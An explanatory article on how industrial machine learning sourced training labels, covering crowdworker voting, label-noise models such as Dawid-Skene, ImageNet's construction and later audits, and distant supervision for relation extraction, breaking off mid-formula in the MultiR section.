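# How industrial machine learning moved from crowdworker labels to model-generated labels

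## Labels, and what a record of their origin contains

In supervised learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns a task from examples. Each example pairs an input, such as a photograph or a message, with a label, which is the answer the program should learn to give. Spam filters and photo search are trained this way, and so, in part, are the language models behind chatbots. Since 2005, large technology firms have gotten labels first from paid online workers, then from databases, then from hand-written programs, and finally from other models. Each change affected how much an engineer could later find out about where a label came from, whether it was right, and how to fix it if it was wrong.

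### What a label does in training

Suppose one user of an online encyclopedia writes to another: "Great work as always. Maybe let an adult check it next time." To train a model to detect harassment, the site needs this message labeled as harassment or not. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) built such a model for English Wikipedia using 115,737 comments. Each comment had about ten judgments from crowdworkers, people paid per small task through an online platform.

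In training, the model reads the message and returns a probability for each possible answer. A formula called the loss function then measures how far that prediction lies from the label. Wulczyn and colleagues used a standard one, the cross-entropy:

H(y, ŷ) = −Σᵢ yᵢ log(ŷᵢ)

Here y is the label, written as a share for each answer, and ŷ is the prediction. If the model gives harassment a probability of 0.8 and the label is "harassment", the loss is −log 0.8, about 0.22. If the label is "not harassment", the same prediction gives a loss of −log 0.2, about 1.61. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, slightly to lower the loss, and moves on to more examples. The formula does not depend on whether the label is correct. When a real insult is labeled "not harassment", this adjustment makes the model slightly less likely to flag similar insults.

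Language models first learn to predict the next word across vast amounts of text. Developers then adapt them by fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In the simplest case, each example is a request, and its label is a complete answer for the model to reproduce. For qualities that are hard to write down, such as tact, developers collect preference labels by having a judge mark the better of two responses to the same request. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes how a second model, the reward model, learns from these pairs to score any response. During reinforcement learning, the language model then produces responses and shifts toward those that score well.

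### Ground truth as a judgment

Engineers often call a dataset's labels its "ground truth". The phrase has been used in remote sensing since the 1960s to mean a measurement taken at ground level, as opposed to a reading of an image taken from far away. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, object that the phrase makes labels sound like plain facts. One of their examples is a widely used mushroom dataset whose labels, edible or poisonous, come from a field guide. The dataset labels mushrooms of unknown edibility as poisonous and no record survives of which ones they were, so a classifier trained on it learns to treat unknown and poisonous mushrooms as the same class.

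Such choices also shape labels on instrument data. Högberg and colleagues discuss a team that trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 terrain types and reached 74% accuracy. The team then merged the types into 5, relabeled the same pixels, and reached 92%. The right set of labels depends on which distinctions the planners of a rover landing need.

Whether a mushroom is poisonous is a fact, and a label can be wrong about it, but the label records a decision somebody made with the categories and knowledge they had. The mushroom case supports this claim, which is narrower than Högberg and colleagues' conclusion that no ground truth is an objective truth.

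There may be no single true answer to whether a comment is harassment. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that labelers often disagree because they hold different views or because several answers are plausible, while common practice treats the disagreement as noise around one true answer. In the Wikipedia data, workers disagreed about most comments, which fits Plank's view but doesn't prove it, because careless workers also disagree. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.45, even though Wulczyn and colleagues had tested several wordings of the question on 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced the most agreement: "Does the comment contain a personal attack or harassment?" The wording that produces the most agreement may not be the one that identifies what the site wants to stop.

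Wulczyn and colleagues also tested whether keeping the workers' disagreement in the labels improved their models. If seven of ten workers call a comment an attack, the usual practice is to record only the majority's verdict, as [0, 1]. They trained a second version of each model on the workers' split, which in this example is [0.3, 0.7]. The second version was better even at predicting the majority's verdict. For their best network, the probability of ranking an attack above a harmless comment rose from 95.9% to 96.6%, and the other three designs also improved.

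### Random noise and systematic error

Some labels are wrong under any interpretation, and it matters whether the errors share a pattern. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. Random errors vary unpredictably from item to item and don't skew the labels in any particular direction. Systematic errors depart from the intended meaning in a consistent way, as when a labeling model keeps misjudging one style of speech.

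Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, borrow a formula from survey research to take a single label apart:

Yᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

Write 1 for harassment and 0 for not. Y is then the label that worker i gives to message j on occasion t, and μ is the true label. The term β is error that comes from the message itself: the remark about letting an adult check has a polite surface, which may mislead nearly everyone. The term ρ is a stable leaning of the worker, who perhaps counts only swearing as harassment, and σ is a passing slip, such as a wrong click at the end of a long shift. Now let n workers judge the message once each and take the average:

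Ȳⱼ = μⱼ + βⱼ + (1/n) Σᵢ ρᵢ + (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢⱼ

As n grows, the slips cancel out. The leanings cancel only if the workers lean in different directions, and β remains however large n is. Ten votes therefore protect well against carelessness but not at all against a message that fools everybody. For tasks such as detecting hate speech, where part of what looks like error is opinion, Chew and colleagues add a second version of the model in which μ differs from person to person.

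Much the same happens across a whole dataset. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) took images of handwritten digits and added 100 randomly labeled copies for every correctly labeled one. A network trained on the mixture still classified 91% of new digits correctly. A hundred random labels spread over ten digits give each digit about ten, and the one clean label lifts the true digit to eleven. The wrong labels roughly cancel out, so the network can learn from that small surplus. Noisier data required more clean labels. To reach 90% accuracy, the network needed about 2,000 clean labels when there were ten noisy labels for each clean one, and about 10,000 when there were fifty. Errors that favored particular wrong digits did little extra harm until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the right one.

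In those experiments, the wrong label could depend on which digit the image showed, but not on anything else about the image. In practice, systematic errors often depend on the particular input. If workers label every sarcastic insult as harmless, the wrong label is the majority label for those insults, and training on ten times as much of this data reinforces the mistake.

Consistent labeling errors can lower accuracy well before they become a majority. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, trained a small text classifier on 2,818 messages that a language model had written and labeled. When they replaced 20% of the labels at random, accuracy fell by 3.4 points, from 86.9% to 83.5%. It fell by 7.4 points when the same share of labels was always changed to one plausible alternative, such as labeling questions about logging in as questions about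 passwords. A simpler classifier based on word counts lost 19.5 points with 40% random errors and 35.1 points with 40% consistent ones. The figures for the main model come from single runs, and Khan and Misri chose the plausible alternatives partly from errors on the test items, which may exaggerate the gap between random and consistent errors. Correct labels still outnumbered wrong ones in every case, so a larger dataset might have recovered some of the loss, but it would not do so if the wrong label were more common than the correct one.

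A model trained on another model's labels can also learn its errors. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) tested this on finding names in text, such as those of people and places. The labeling model had also erred on 79% of the names that the trained model missed and 55% of those it gave the wrong type. Some passages are hard for any model, so part of this overlap may not come from the labels.

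### Provenance, audit and label debugging

Provenance, audits and label debugging depend on different information. A label's provenance is the record of who or what produced it, from which input, under which instructions and when. An audit checks a dataset's labels, or how they were made, against independent evidence. Label debugging means tracing a model's mistake to faulty labels or a faulty label source and correcting the fault.

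An audit can find wrong labels without any record of where the labels came from. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) checked ten well-known test sets, the held-back examples on which researchers score their models. They used a model's predictions for examples it had not trained on to estimate how often each category was mislabeled as each other one (a tiger is more likely to be labeled "cheetah" than "CD player"), and so how many labels were wrong. They then flagged that number of examples, choosing those where the model most strongly favored another label. Five crowdworkers reviewed each flagged example that was sent to them, and the label counted as an error if fewer than three upheld it. About half of these labels failed. The researchers estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across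 the ten test sets, and that 2,916 of 50,000 were wrong in the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs.

Northcutt and colleagues also found that most of these errors were systematic, so they probably had common causes. For 1,428 of the 2,916 faulty ImageNet labels, most of the workers agreed on a replacement, so an engineer with the results can correct those labels and discard the other 1,488 images. But the results do not show which step of the labeling process went wrong, or which other images went through the same step.

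*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) documents its own work far better. The task is to choose the dictionary sense in which a sentence uses a word, and the team audited a test set that earlier researchers had corrected once. Eight variants of a language model voted on all 4,917 items, and an item went to review if at least six disputed its label. Three professional lexicographers then judged the 363 selected items separately, without being told the existing label. If two of the three agreed on a sense, it became the label. The review changed 211 labels and removed 56 items. In one sentence about "the past week", the old label specified seven days starting on a Sunday, so a model that correctly chose the ordinary sense was marked wrong.

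For every changed label, the new version records the three reviewers' choices and the rule used to decide between them. A reader can see how the new label was chosen, but not why an earlier annotator chose the Sunday. No one reviewed the other 4,554 items, so any error that the models shared with the old label would remain.

Philippov and colleagues also had language models relabel a standard training set for the task. Older systems retrained on the new labels, with no other change, improved by several points on test sets that had not been relabeled. This method fixes labels without identifying what was wrong with them, and it works when an engineer can afford to replace every label and has a better labeler.

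Practitioners in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) described debugging by using provenance to trace a fault back to whatever had changed upstream. The study also found that provenance was often disconnected from the monitoring that raised the alarm. The gap is even wider for language models. *DebugLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers can see a model write insecure code but lack a principled way to locate the training data that taught it to.

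### Four levels of transparency

How much debugging is possible depends on how much of the labeling process is on record. Stanford DAWN's *Using Provenance to Debug Training Data for Software 2.0*, a post from a university project on machine learning tools, sets out four levels. The harassment example might leave these records, each level adding to the one above it:

| Level | What the record holds for the message |
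|---|---|
| 1. Final label only | Not harassment |
| 2. Several labels per item | Six workers: not harassment. Four workers: harassment |
| 3. Metadata about the sources | The six worked on Monday from the first version of the instructions, the four on Thursday from the second |
| 4. Code or reasons behind each label | The six: "No swearing and no threat, so the rules allow it." The four: "It calls the other user a child" |

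At level 1 an engineer can look for labels that differ from a model's predictions, have someone review them, and correct them one by one, as Northcutt and colleagues did. In this case the search may well find nothing, because a model trained on many messages from the same Monday would have learned to predict the same label.

With Level 2, statistical methods can estimate each worker's accuracy from the pattern of agreement and disagreement, and give more weight to the better workers. They can also look for kinds of input, such as sarcasm, on which usually reliable workers fail. Hidden dependence between workers can mislead these methods. The six workers agree with one another, so they look reliable, and a method that treats all ten as independent counts one bad instruction six times. Stanford DAWN gives the example of workers from one region who share a sense of musical genre. With enough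 data, software can use the votes alone to detect pairs of sources that err together. It needs more information to detect larger groups or to work with smaller datasets.

That information first appears at level 3. An engineer who sees that the six votes share a date and a set of instructions can count them as one vote, or discard Monday's batch and pay to have it labeled again. The engineer still has to guess what was wrong with the instructions.

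At level 4, the engineer no longer has to guess. They can rewrite the rule about swearing and threats, find every message that a worker approved because of it, and relabel only those. If a short program supplied the labels, the engineer can edit the code and run it again over the dataset. Level 4 fits other sources less well, because people do not always know why they chose an answer, and a neural network's parameters cannot be read as a list of rules.

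Higher levels of transparency also cost more, because subject experts have to write down how they label. In Stanford DAWN's early results, more transparency almost always led to a better final model. On a set of mammograms, however, a lower level did as well as a higher one, which suggests that the expense is not always worthwhile.

The real Wikipedia data sit at about level 3. The public release, *Wikipedia Talk Labels*, contains the individual votes and some demographic data on the workers. The nearest thing to a reason for a vote is a set of boxes on the form, where workers could mark an attack as aimed at the recipient, aimed at a third party, or quoted. Wulczyn and colleagues collected those answers but did not use them in their study. They also ran the finished classifier on all 63 million comments in their collection, and by their measure its labels were as good as the pooled judgment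 of three crowdworkers. Tracing a wrong label among those 63 million leads first to the classifier, and then to the votes that trained it.

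## Labels from crowdworkers, 2005 to 2015

Until the mid-2000s, a research group that needed labels usually trained a few annotators and paid them for long stretches of work. In 2005 Amazon launched Mechanical Turk, a website where workers could be paid for each labeling task they completed. *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow et al., 2008) describes how it works. A requester posts a batch of short online forms, sets a small payment for each, and chooses how many different accounts should complete it. Workers choose which forms to fill in and how many. The requester then approves or rejects the work and can pay bonuses. Requesters can also restrict a task to workers who have passed a test or have a good record on earlier tasks.

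Each answer comes with an account ID, so a requester can see which answers came from the same worker. But the accounts are anonymous, and a person can break the rules by opening several, so ten votes on an item may come from fewer than ten people.

### Non-experts compared with experts

Snow and colleagues chose five language tasks that already had expert labels and bought ten judgments of each item. They paid $25.82 for 21,690 labels.

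| Task | Labels | Cost | Ten workers combined | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate the emotions in a headline | 7,000 | $2.00 | Correlation of 0.694 with experts | One expert: 0.603 |
| Rate how similar two words are | 300 | $0.20 | Correlation of 0.952 with earlier ratings | An earlier study: 0.958 |
| Decide whether one sentence follows from another | 8,000 | $8.00 | 89.7% correct | Experts agreed with each other on 91% to 96% |
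| Decide which of two events came first | 4,620 | $13.86 | 94% correct | No expert figure for this version |
| Choose the sense of "president" | 1,770 | $1.76 | 99.4% correct | Best software: 98% |

The work was often fast. Ten workers finished the word-similarity task in under 11 minutes, although the sentence task took 89 hours.

To find out how many workers equal one expert, the researchers used the headlines, which six experts had rated for six emotions and for overall positive or negative feeling. They averaged the ratings of every possible group of two, three or more workers and measured how closely each average matched the experts' ratings. For this task, four workers matched one expert on average, but the number varied by emotion. Two workers were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, while surprise took nine, and even ten fell slightly short for fear.

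In the "president" task, the workers' majority disagreed with the expert label only once, on a sentence about the Egyptian president visiting Libya. Nine of the ten workers correctly rejected the expert label, which identified him as the head of a company.

Snow and colleagues also trained a simple emotion-scoring program on 100 headlines and tested it on 900 others. For five of the seven ratings, training on one non-expert judgment per headline gave better results on average than training on one expert's judgments. The researchers suggest that every labeler, including experts, has biases, and that labels from several workers mix those biases together.

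Workers varied widely in accuracy, and a few of them did much of the work, so a careless one could damage a large part of a dataset. The researchers corrected for this with a small number of expert-labeled items. For a question with the answers Y and N, they computed:

log [P(x = Y | votes) / P(x = N | votes)] = Σ_w log [P(y_w | x = Y) / P(y_w | x = N)] + log [P(x = Y) / P(x = N)]

Here x is the true label and y_w is the vote of worker w. Each term in the sum is one worker's vote, weighted by how that worker did on the expert-labeled items, and the last term reflects how common each answer is. A worker who is right 80% of the time on both answers gets a weight of log(0.8/0.2), about 1.39, and one who is right 60% of the time gets about 0.41, so the better worker outvotes three of the weaker ones. Random guessers get a weight of zero, and workers who are usually wrong get a negative weight,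 so their votes count toward the opposite answer. Averaged over groups of two to ten workers, this weighting raised accuracy by 4.0 points on the sentence task and 3.4 points on the event task.

### Building ImageNet

ImageNet, which began at Princeton University, was meant to provide pictures for most of the noun categories in WordNet, a database that groups English synonyms and arranges them in a hierarchy, with "Burmese cat" under "cat", for example. In her 2010 slides, *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things*, Fei-Fei Li estimated the work using these figures: 40,000 categories, 10,000 candidate pictures for each, three people to check each picture, and two pictures checked per second. That comes to 600 million seconds, or about 19 years without a break. The team discovered crowdsourcing in the summer of 2008. It had 3 million images by that December and 11 million by April 2010.

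*ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) describes how its team collected and labeled photographs. The team searched for each category's synonyms on several image search engines. To get more results, they added words from the parent category, searching for "whippet dog" as well as "whippet", and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This produced over 10,000 candidates per category on average, most of them wrong. Workers then saw a set of candidates with the category's definition and a link to Wikipedia, and clicked every picture that contained the object, even if it also contained other things. Some workers did not read the definitions and could misunderstand a category such as "keyboard" in the sense of a rack for hanging keys, so the team added a short quiz on the definitions.

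The number of votes needed depended on the category. For each one, the team had at least ten people vote on a first sample of images. From this sample it built a table giving the probability that an image was good after any given set of votes. Part of the table for two categories looks like this:

| Votes | "Cat" | "Burmese cat" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 yes | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| 2 yes | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| 3 yes | 0.99 | 0.90 |
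| 2 yes, 1 no | 0.85 | 0.68 |

For the remaining images, the team kept collecting votes until the probability passed a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, for example, two yes votes would be enough to accept an image as a cat, but even three would not be enough for a Burmese cat. A separate group later checked 80 categories at each level of the hierarchy and judged 99.7% of the images correct on average.

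The team had also considered having software share the work. In *Where have we been?* (2017), Fei-Fei Li and Deng gave the objection on a slide: "Machine-generated datasets can only match the best algorithms of the time." Suppose that the best cat detector of 2008 missed cats seen from behind. If it had chosen the pictures, the "cat" category would have contained no such cats, and a network trained on the collection would have learned to miss them too. If the same detector had labeled the test set, a better network would have been scored as wrong for finding them. People can recognize a cat from behind, so their labels can be used to train and test networks for abilities that no existing software has.

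This argument is strong for test sets, but for training sets its strength depends on the kind of error. The digit experiment by Rolnick and colleagues showed that a model can be more accurate than its training labels when the label errors cancel out, but errors from a detector's blind spots do not cancel out. ImageNet's labels were also less purely human than the slide implies, because workers only accepted or rejected images that search engines had found.

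### Redundancy, known answers and the Dawid-Skene model

Buying several votes per item is the simplest form of quality control. Suppose three workers each judge correctly 80% of the time whether a message is harassment, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

So the majority is right 89.6% of the time, and with nine such workers the figure rises to 98.0%. The table below shows how often the majority is right when one worker guesses, or when every worker mislabels some of the same messages. In the last two rows, each worker is still right 80% of the time overall.

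| Three workers | Two workers agree, on average | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, each right 80% of the time | 68% | 89.6% |
| One of them guesses at random | 56% | 80.0% |
| 10% of messages fool all three; other errors are independent | 82% | 86.9% |
| 20% of messages fool all three; no other errors | 100% | 80.0% |

One random guesser cancels the benefit of voting by deciding every case on which the other two workers split, though the low agreement is a sign of the problem. When all the workers misread the same messages, agreement rises while the majority label becomes less accurate. Adding workers then helps little, and in the third row nine workers would reach only 89.9%. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) makes the same objection to the common practice of judging a dataset by how often its labelers agree.

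Requesters can catch workers who guess by mixing in questions with known answers, often called gold questions, and checking how each worker does on them. Suppose there are 20 yes-or-no gold questions and the requester keeps anyone who gets at least 14 right. About 6% of random guessers would pass, and about 9% of workers who are right 80% of the time would fail. Gold questions can also reveal a bias that workers share, but only if the questions include some of the messages that fool people and someone who was not fooled wrote the answers.

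Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, had shown how to estimate each person's error rates without any known answers. They worked on medical records, where several doctors may take the same patient's history and nobody knows which version is correct. Their model has two sets of unknowns. One is πₖ, the share of items whose true label is k. The other is θⱼ(k, m), the probability that worker j answers m when the true label is k. If these were known, the probability of each possible true label zᵢ for item i would follow from the votes yᵢⱼ:

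P(zᵢ = k | votes) ∝ πₖ × Πⱼ θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ)

The sign ∝ means that the results must still be scaled to add up to 1. Passonneau and Carpenter give an example with two possible labels, and its numbers can be applied to harassment. Suppose 20% of messages are harassment.

| Worker | Says "harassment" when it is | Says "harassment" when it is not | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 40% | Harassment |
| 2 | 65% | 30% | Harassment |
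| 3 | 90% | 20% | Not harassment |

- Harassment: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975
- Not harassment: 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768

After scaling, the probability of harassment is only 11%, although two of the three workers voted for it. This is because the first two often flag harmless messages, and the third rarely misses a real case.

In practice the error rates are unknown, so the method alternates between guessing the labels and guessing the error rates. It can start from the majority vote on each item. Write pᵢ(k) for the current probability that item i has the true label k. The method then re-estimates the unknowns:

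πₖ = average of pᵢ(k) over all items

θⱼ(k, m) = (sum of pᵢ(k) over items that worker j labeled m) / (sum of pᵢ(k) over all items that worker j labeled)

It puts these values into the first formula to get new label probabilities and repeats both steps until the numbers converge. Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure", though *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (2018) notes that it finds only a locally best solution.

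If the error rates are known, the model gives a random guesser's vote no weight. In the second row of the earlier table, this leaves two good workers, who disagree on 32% of messages. Overall accuracy is still 80%, because the model has no information to break those ties. But when the two workers agree, their label is right 94% of the time, and the requester now knows which messages need another vote.

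The model does much worse when workers share a bias, because it assumes that they err independently once the true label is fixed. In the third row of the table, where harassment and harmless messages are equally common, the votes fit the model perfectly if each worker is right 90% of the time. The model would therefore estimate 90% accuracy, when the real figure is 80%, and treat the wrong labels as nearly certain on messages that every worker mislabeled. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) extends the model with effects for each item, including its difficulty, so that it can predict more errors on hard items. But when all the workers give the same wrong answer, the votes look just like those on an easy item, and only outside evidence can expose the mistake.

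### What researchers published about their labelers

People who used crowdworker-labeled data from these years received much less information about how it was labeled than the platforms and requesters had. The platform tied every vote to an account, and the requester had the instructions on file. In principle, the records should have been excellent, since workers also did not yet have chatbots that could answer for them.

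Geiger, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Garbage In, Garbage Out?*, examined 164 papers, mostly preprints, about classifying posts on Twitter. For 74 of them, the researchers had collected new labels from people. The team looked for basic facts about the process:

| Missing from the paper | Papers, out of 74 |
|---|---|
| Who did the labeling | 18 (24%) |
| What instructions the labelers had | 35 (47%) |
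| Whether several people labeled the same item | 34 (46%) |
| How the labelers were trained | 63 (85%) |
| A link to the labeled data | 66 (89%) |

Eleven of the 74 used crowdworkers, and none of the eleven stated what they paid.

A follow-up, *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (Geiger, Cope and colleagues, 2021), covered more fields. It examined 200 papers from 2013 to 2018 across the sciences and humanities, 45 of which involved new labels from people. In 42% of those 45, the researchers did not say who the labelers were, and in 69% they did not say whether more than one person had labeled each item. None reported using a crowdwork platform. The two studies show that researchers often left out how people had labeled their data, but the evidence about crowdworkers comes from only eleven papers. The researchers may have kept some of the missing details in their own files, where outsiders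 could not use them.

Even when researchers released a dataset, they often reduced the votes on each item to a single label. ImageNet's public release sorts images into categories but omits the individual votes, so users cannot tell an image that everyone accepted from one that barely passed the threshold, or find the other images that a careless worker approved. On the four-level scale described earlier, ImageNet's makers had the material for level 3 but released level 1. Snow and colleagues, by contrast, put their full experimental design and all their collected labels online, so anyone can still apply a newer model, such as the one by Han and colleagues, to those votes.

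### What later audits found

The test-set audit by Northcutt and colleagues found error rates from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to about 10% for QuickDraw, a collection of sketches. Crowdworkers had labeled only some of the ten datasets, so the 3.3% average does not measure their accuracy. In ImageNet, the audit found 2,916 wrong labels, about 6% of the total, but it checked only images that software had flagged. Experts therefore reviewed 1,934 images, some flagged and some not, spending an average of 67 seconds on each, compared with the crowdworkers' 5. They found label problems in 16% of the unflagged images, which raised the estimate for ImageNet to about 20%.

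That is far from the 99.7% of images that the first checkers had approved. Part of the gap arose because ImageNet's workers decided only whether a picture contained a given object, but researchers later used the same labels as the one correct answer for each picture. If a photograph of a cat on a sofa is labeled "sofa", a model that answers "cat" is marked wrong. More than half of the problems that the experts found in unflagged images were cases where two labels fit and the dataset recorded only one. The samples also differed, since the first check covered only mammals and vehicles.

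Correcting the labels hardly changed how 34 models ranked on the whole ImageNet test, but it nearly reversed their order on the images with a clear replacement label. On those images, NASNet, a large network, fell from first to 29th, while ResNet-18, a small one, rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large networks had learned the labelers' systematic mistakes. Part of the reversal may instead have occurred because a network from the ResNet family had flagged the images and proposed the replacement labels, which could favor other networks in that family.

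Some faults lay in the categories themselves. For *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019), Yang, Qinami and colleagues, including Li and Deng, reviewed the 2,832 categories of people in the full ImageNet. Twelve graduate students flagged 1,593 as unsafe, either because the name was a slur or other offensive term or because applying it to a stranger could cause offense, as with religion or sexual orientation. Crowdworkers then rated how easily they could picture each of the other 1,239 on a scale from 1 to 5, and only 158 scored 4 or higher. Some of the ratings are odd, such as the perfect 5 for "daughter", since nothing visible distinguishes a daughter from any other girl or woman.

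Yang and colleagues explain how such categories got past so many votes. The names came from WordNet, and in 2009 the ImageNet team had removed only those whose definitions were marked "offensive" or something similar. Workers voted on the pictures, not on whether the category should exist, and people tend to answer yes when asked if something is in an image. The search engines added another bias. Nobody can reliably tell from a photograph that a person is Bahamian, but a search for the word returns people in traditional Bahamian costume, and workers reasonably accept them. This is the shared error from the earlier table, caused here by how the team had chosen the pictures.

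Both audits were possible because the pictures were public, so new people could judge them again. ImageNet's makers had also published their vocabulary, their search method and their question to workers, which let Yang and colleagues trace the bad categories to particular steps. Northcutt and colleagues could use freely available trained models to decide which labels to check first, and crowdworkers to check them cheaply. But the official ImageNet test labels are secret, so they had to audit the validation set, and three other datasets had no common numbering, which made it hard to match a correction to its example.

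Neither team had the original votes, which limited what they could repair. Yang and colleagues could plan to remove 600,040 images by deleting 1,593 offensive categories from a list. No such list existed for mislabeled photographs, so reviewers had to find each one separately.

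## Labels from databases and hashtags, 2009 to 2018

Crowdworkers were cheap, but someone still had to look at every item. Distant supervision removes that step. A program infers the labels by matching data against an existing source, such as a database of facts or the hashtags people put on their photos. Craven and Kumlien tried this in 1999 by matching a database of yeast proteins to research paper abstracts. The idea became widely known ten years later, when a team at Stanford applied it to Wikipedia.

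### Matching a database to text

Relation extraction means finding in text how two named things are connected, for example that a person was born in a certain city. The standard hand-labeled collections for this task held about 17,000 examples. In *Distant supervision for relation extraction without labeled data*, Mintz, Bills and colleagues at Stanford (2009) replaced them with Freebase, a free online database that took many of its facts from the tables in Wikipedia articles. They kept the 102 relations with the most facts, which left 1.8 million facts connecting 940,000 entities, such as people, places and films.

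To build the training set, software found the names in 800,000 Wikipedia articles. Whenever a sentence mentioned two entities that Freebase linked, the software recorded features of the sentence, such as the words between the two names and the grammatical path from one to the other. It then pooled the features from all the sentences that mentioned the same pair and labeled the pool with the pair's Freebase relation. A classifier trained on these pools learned how strongly each feature indicated each relation.

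Suppose Freebase lists Richmond as a place in Virginia and Nantes as a place in France. The phrase "Richmond, the capital of Virginia" then counts as evidence for the location relation, and its wording later helps the classifier recognize the same relation in "Vienna, the capital of Austria". A sentence about how Henry's Edict of Nantes helped the Protestants of France also counts as evidence, although it has little to do with where Nantes is. Mintz and colleagues knew that a single sentence could mislead, so they relied on the classifier to combine a very large number of features, which helps offset the bad ones.

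The classifier also needed examples of unrelated pairs, so the team picked random pairs that Freebase did not link, knowing that some were related but that the relation was missing from the database.

On 400,000 other articles, the system extracted 10,000 new facts, of which 67.6% were true. The labels had not required crowdworkers, but workers on Mechanical Turk checked the results by judging samples from the ten relations that the classifier predicted most often. Among the top 1,000 predictions for each relation, the share that were true ranged from 42% for county seats to 91% for places of birth. Film relations were hard to tell apart because "Steven Spielberg's film *Saving Private Ryan*" could mean that Spielberg was the director, the writer or the producer.

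### How often a matched sentence is wrong

*Modeling Relations and Their Mentions without Labeled Text* (Riedel, Yao and McCallum, 2010) states the strongest form of the one assumption the method depends on, that if two entities are related, every sentence that mentions both expresses that relation. Mintz and colleagues had written only that any such sentence "might" express it, but their program still pooled all of them.

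Riedel and colleagues tested the assumption by reading samples of 100 matched sentences for each of three relations, from Wikipedia and from the *New York Times*. A year later, Hoffmann, Zhang and colleagues repeated the check on *New York Times* sentences in *Knowledge-Based Weak Supervision for Information Extraction of Overlapping Relations* (2011). The table gives the share of matched sentences that did not express the relation.

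| Relation | Wikipedia, 2010 check | *New York Times*, 2010 check | *New York Times*, 2011 check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | 20% | 38% | 59% |
| Place of birth | 20% | 35% | 88% |
| One place contains another | 10% | 20% | 49% |

In the 2010 check, the assumption failed on average for 31% of the newspaper sentences. For Wikipedia, Riedel and colleagues give an average of 13%, though the figures in their own table come to about 17%. The assumption fails more often for the newspaper because its articles report events. A story may name a woman and her country because she took part in an event there, without mentioning that she is a citizen. Wikipedia articles describe their subjects more directly, and many of Freebase's facts came from them.

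The gap between the two newspaper checks, 35% and 88%, is harder to explain. The samples are too small to give exact figures, but chance alone could not produce a gap that large. The teams may have drawn their sentences from different years or used different standards for judging whether a sentence "expresses" a birthplace. Either way, 31% is better read as a low estimate than a settled error rate.

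These errors are systematic. According to Freebase, Roger McNamee founded the investment firm Elevation Partners, and one newspaper article called him "a managing director" there. The matching rule labels that phrase as evidence of founding a company. Founders often hold such posts, so the same labeling error recurs across many pairs of founders and companies.

### Requiring only one true sentence

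Riedel and colleagues replaced the assumption with a weaker one: if two entities are related, at least one of the sentences that mention both expresses the relation. The program then has to work out which one. Let x be all the sentences that name a certain pair, and y the relation between the two, or "none". For each sentence i, let zᵢ be 1 if the sentence expresses the relation and 0 if not. The model gives each combination a probability:

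P(y, z | x) = (1/Zₓ) × Φᵣ(y) × Φⱼₒᵢₙ(y, z, x) × Πᵢ Φₘ(zᵢ, xᵢ)

Φᵣ reflects the model's overall bias toward each relation, and Φₘ scores the wording of each sentence. Φⱼₒᵢₙ connects the wording to the relation, but only for sentences where zᵢ is 1. Zₓ scales the results to add up to 1.

Nobody has labeled the individual sentences, so training relies on a scoring rule for guesses about which sentences express the relation. If Freebase links the pair, a guess earns 1 point for marking at least one sentence and loses 1 point for marking none. If Freebase does not link the pair, the guess loses 1 point for every sentence it marks. Choosing the right relation earns a separate point. Training compares successive guesses and adjusts the model whenever the model ranks the lower-scoring one higher. For McNamee, the model can mark a sentence saying that he founded the firm, ignore the one about the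 managing director, and still earn the full score.

The team trained this model on the newspaper's articles from 2005 and 2006 and tested it on those from 2007. Two people judged the top 1,000 predictions, and 91% were correct, compared with 87% for a model that used the old assumption. For the relation between founders and companies, precision in the top 100 rose from 45% to 72%. Most of the old model's mistakes on this relation came from phrases such as "director of". A third model, which had the new structure but kept the old assumption, did worse than the old model. This suggests the improvement came from the weaker assumption and not from the new structure.

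The new model still made some of the "director of" mistakes. When only one sentence mentions a pair of entities, assuming that at least one sentence expresses their relation is the same as assuming that all of them do, so the model has to treat that sentence as expressing the relation even if it doesn't.

Hoffmann and colleagues dealt with another limit. Steve Jobs both founded Apple and ran it, but the earlier models allowed only one relation per pair. Of the Freebase facts that matched sentences in the 2007 newspaper, 18.3% overlapped with another in this way. In the new system, MultiR, zᵢ is the name of a relation or "none", and each relation r has its own yes-or-no variable:

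yʳ = 1 if zᵢ = r for at least one sentence i, and 0 otherwise

During training, MultiR picks the likeliest relation for every sentence and compares the resulting set of facts with Freebase. If the two sets differ, it finds the likeliest choices that would have produced Freebase's facts, and changes its weights θ:

θ ← θ + φ(x, z\*) − φ(x, z′)

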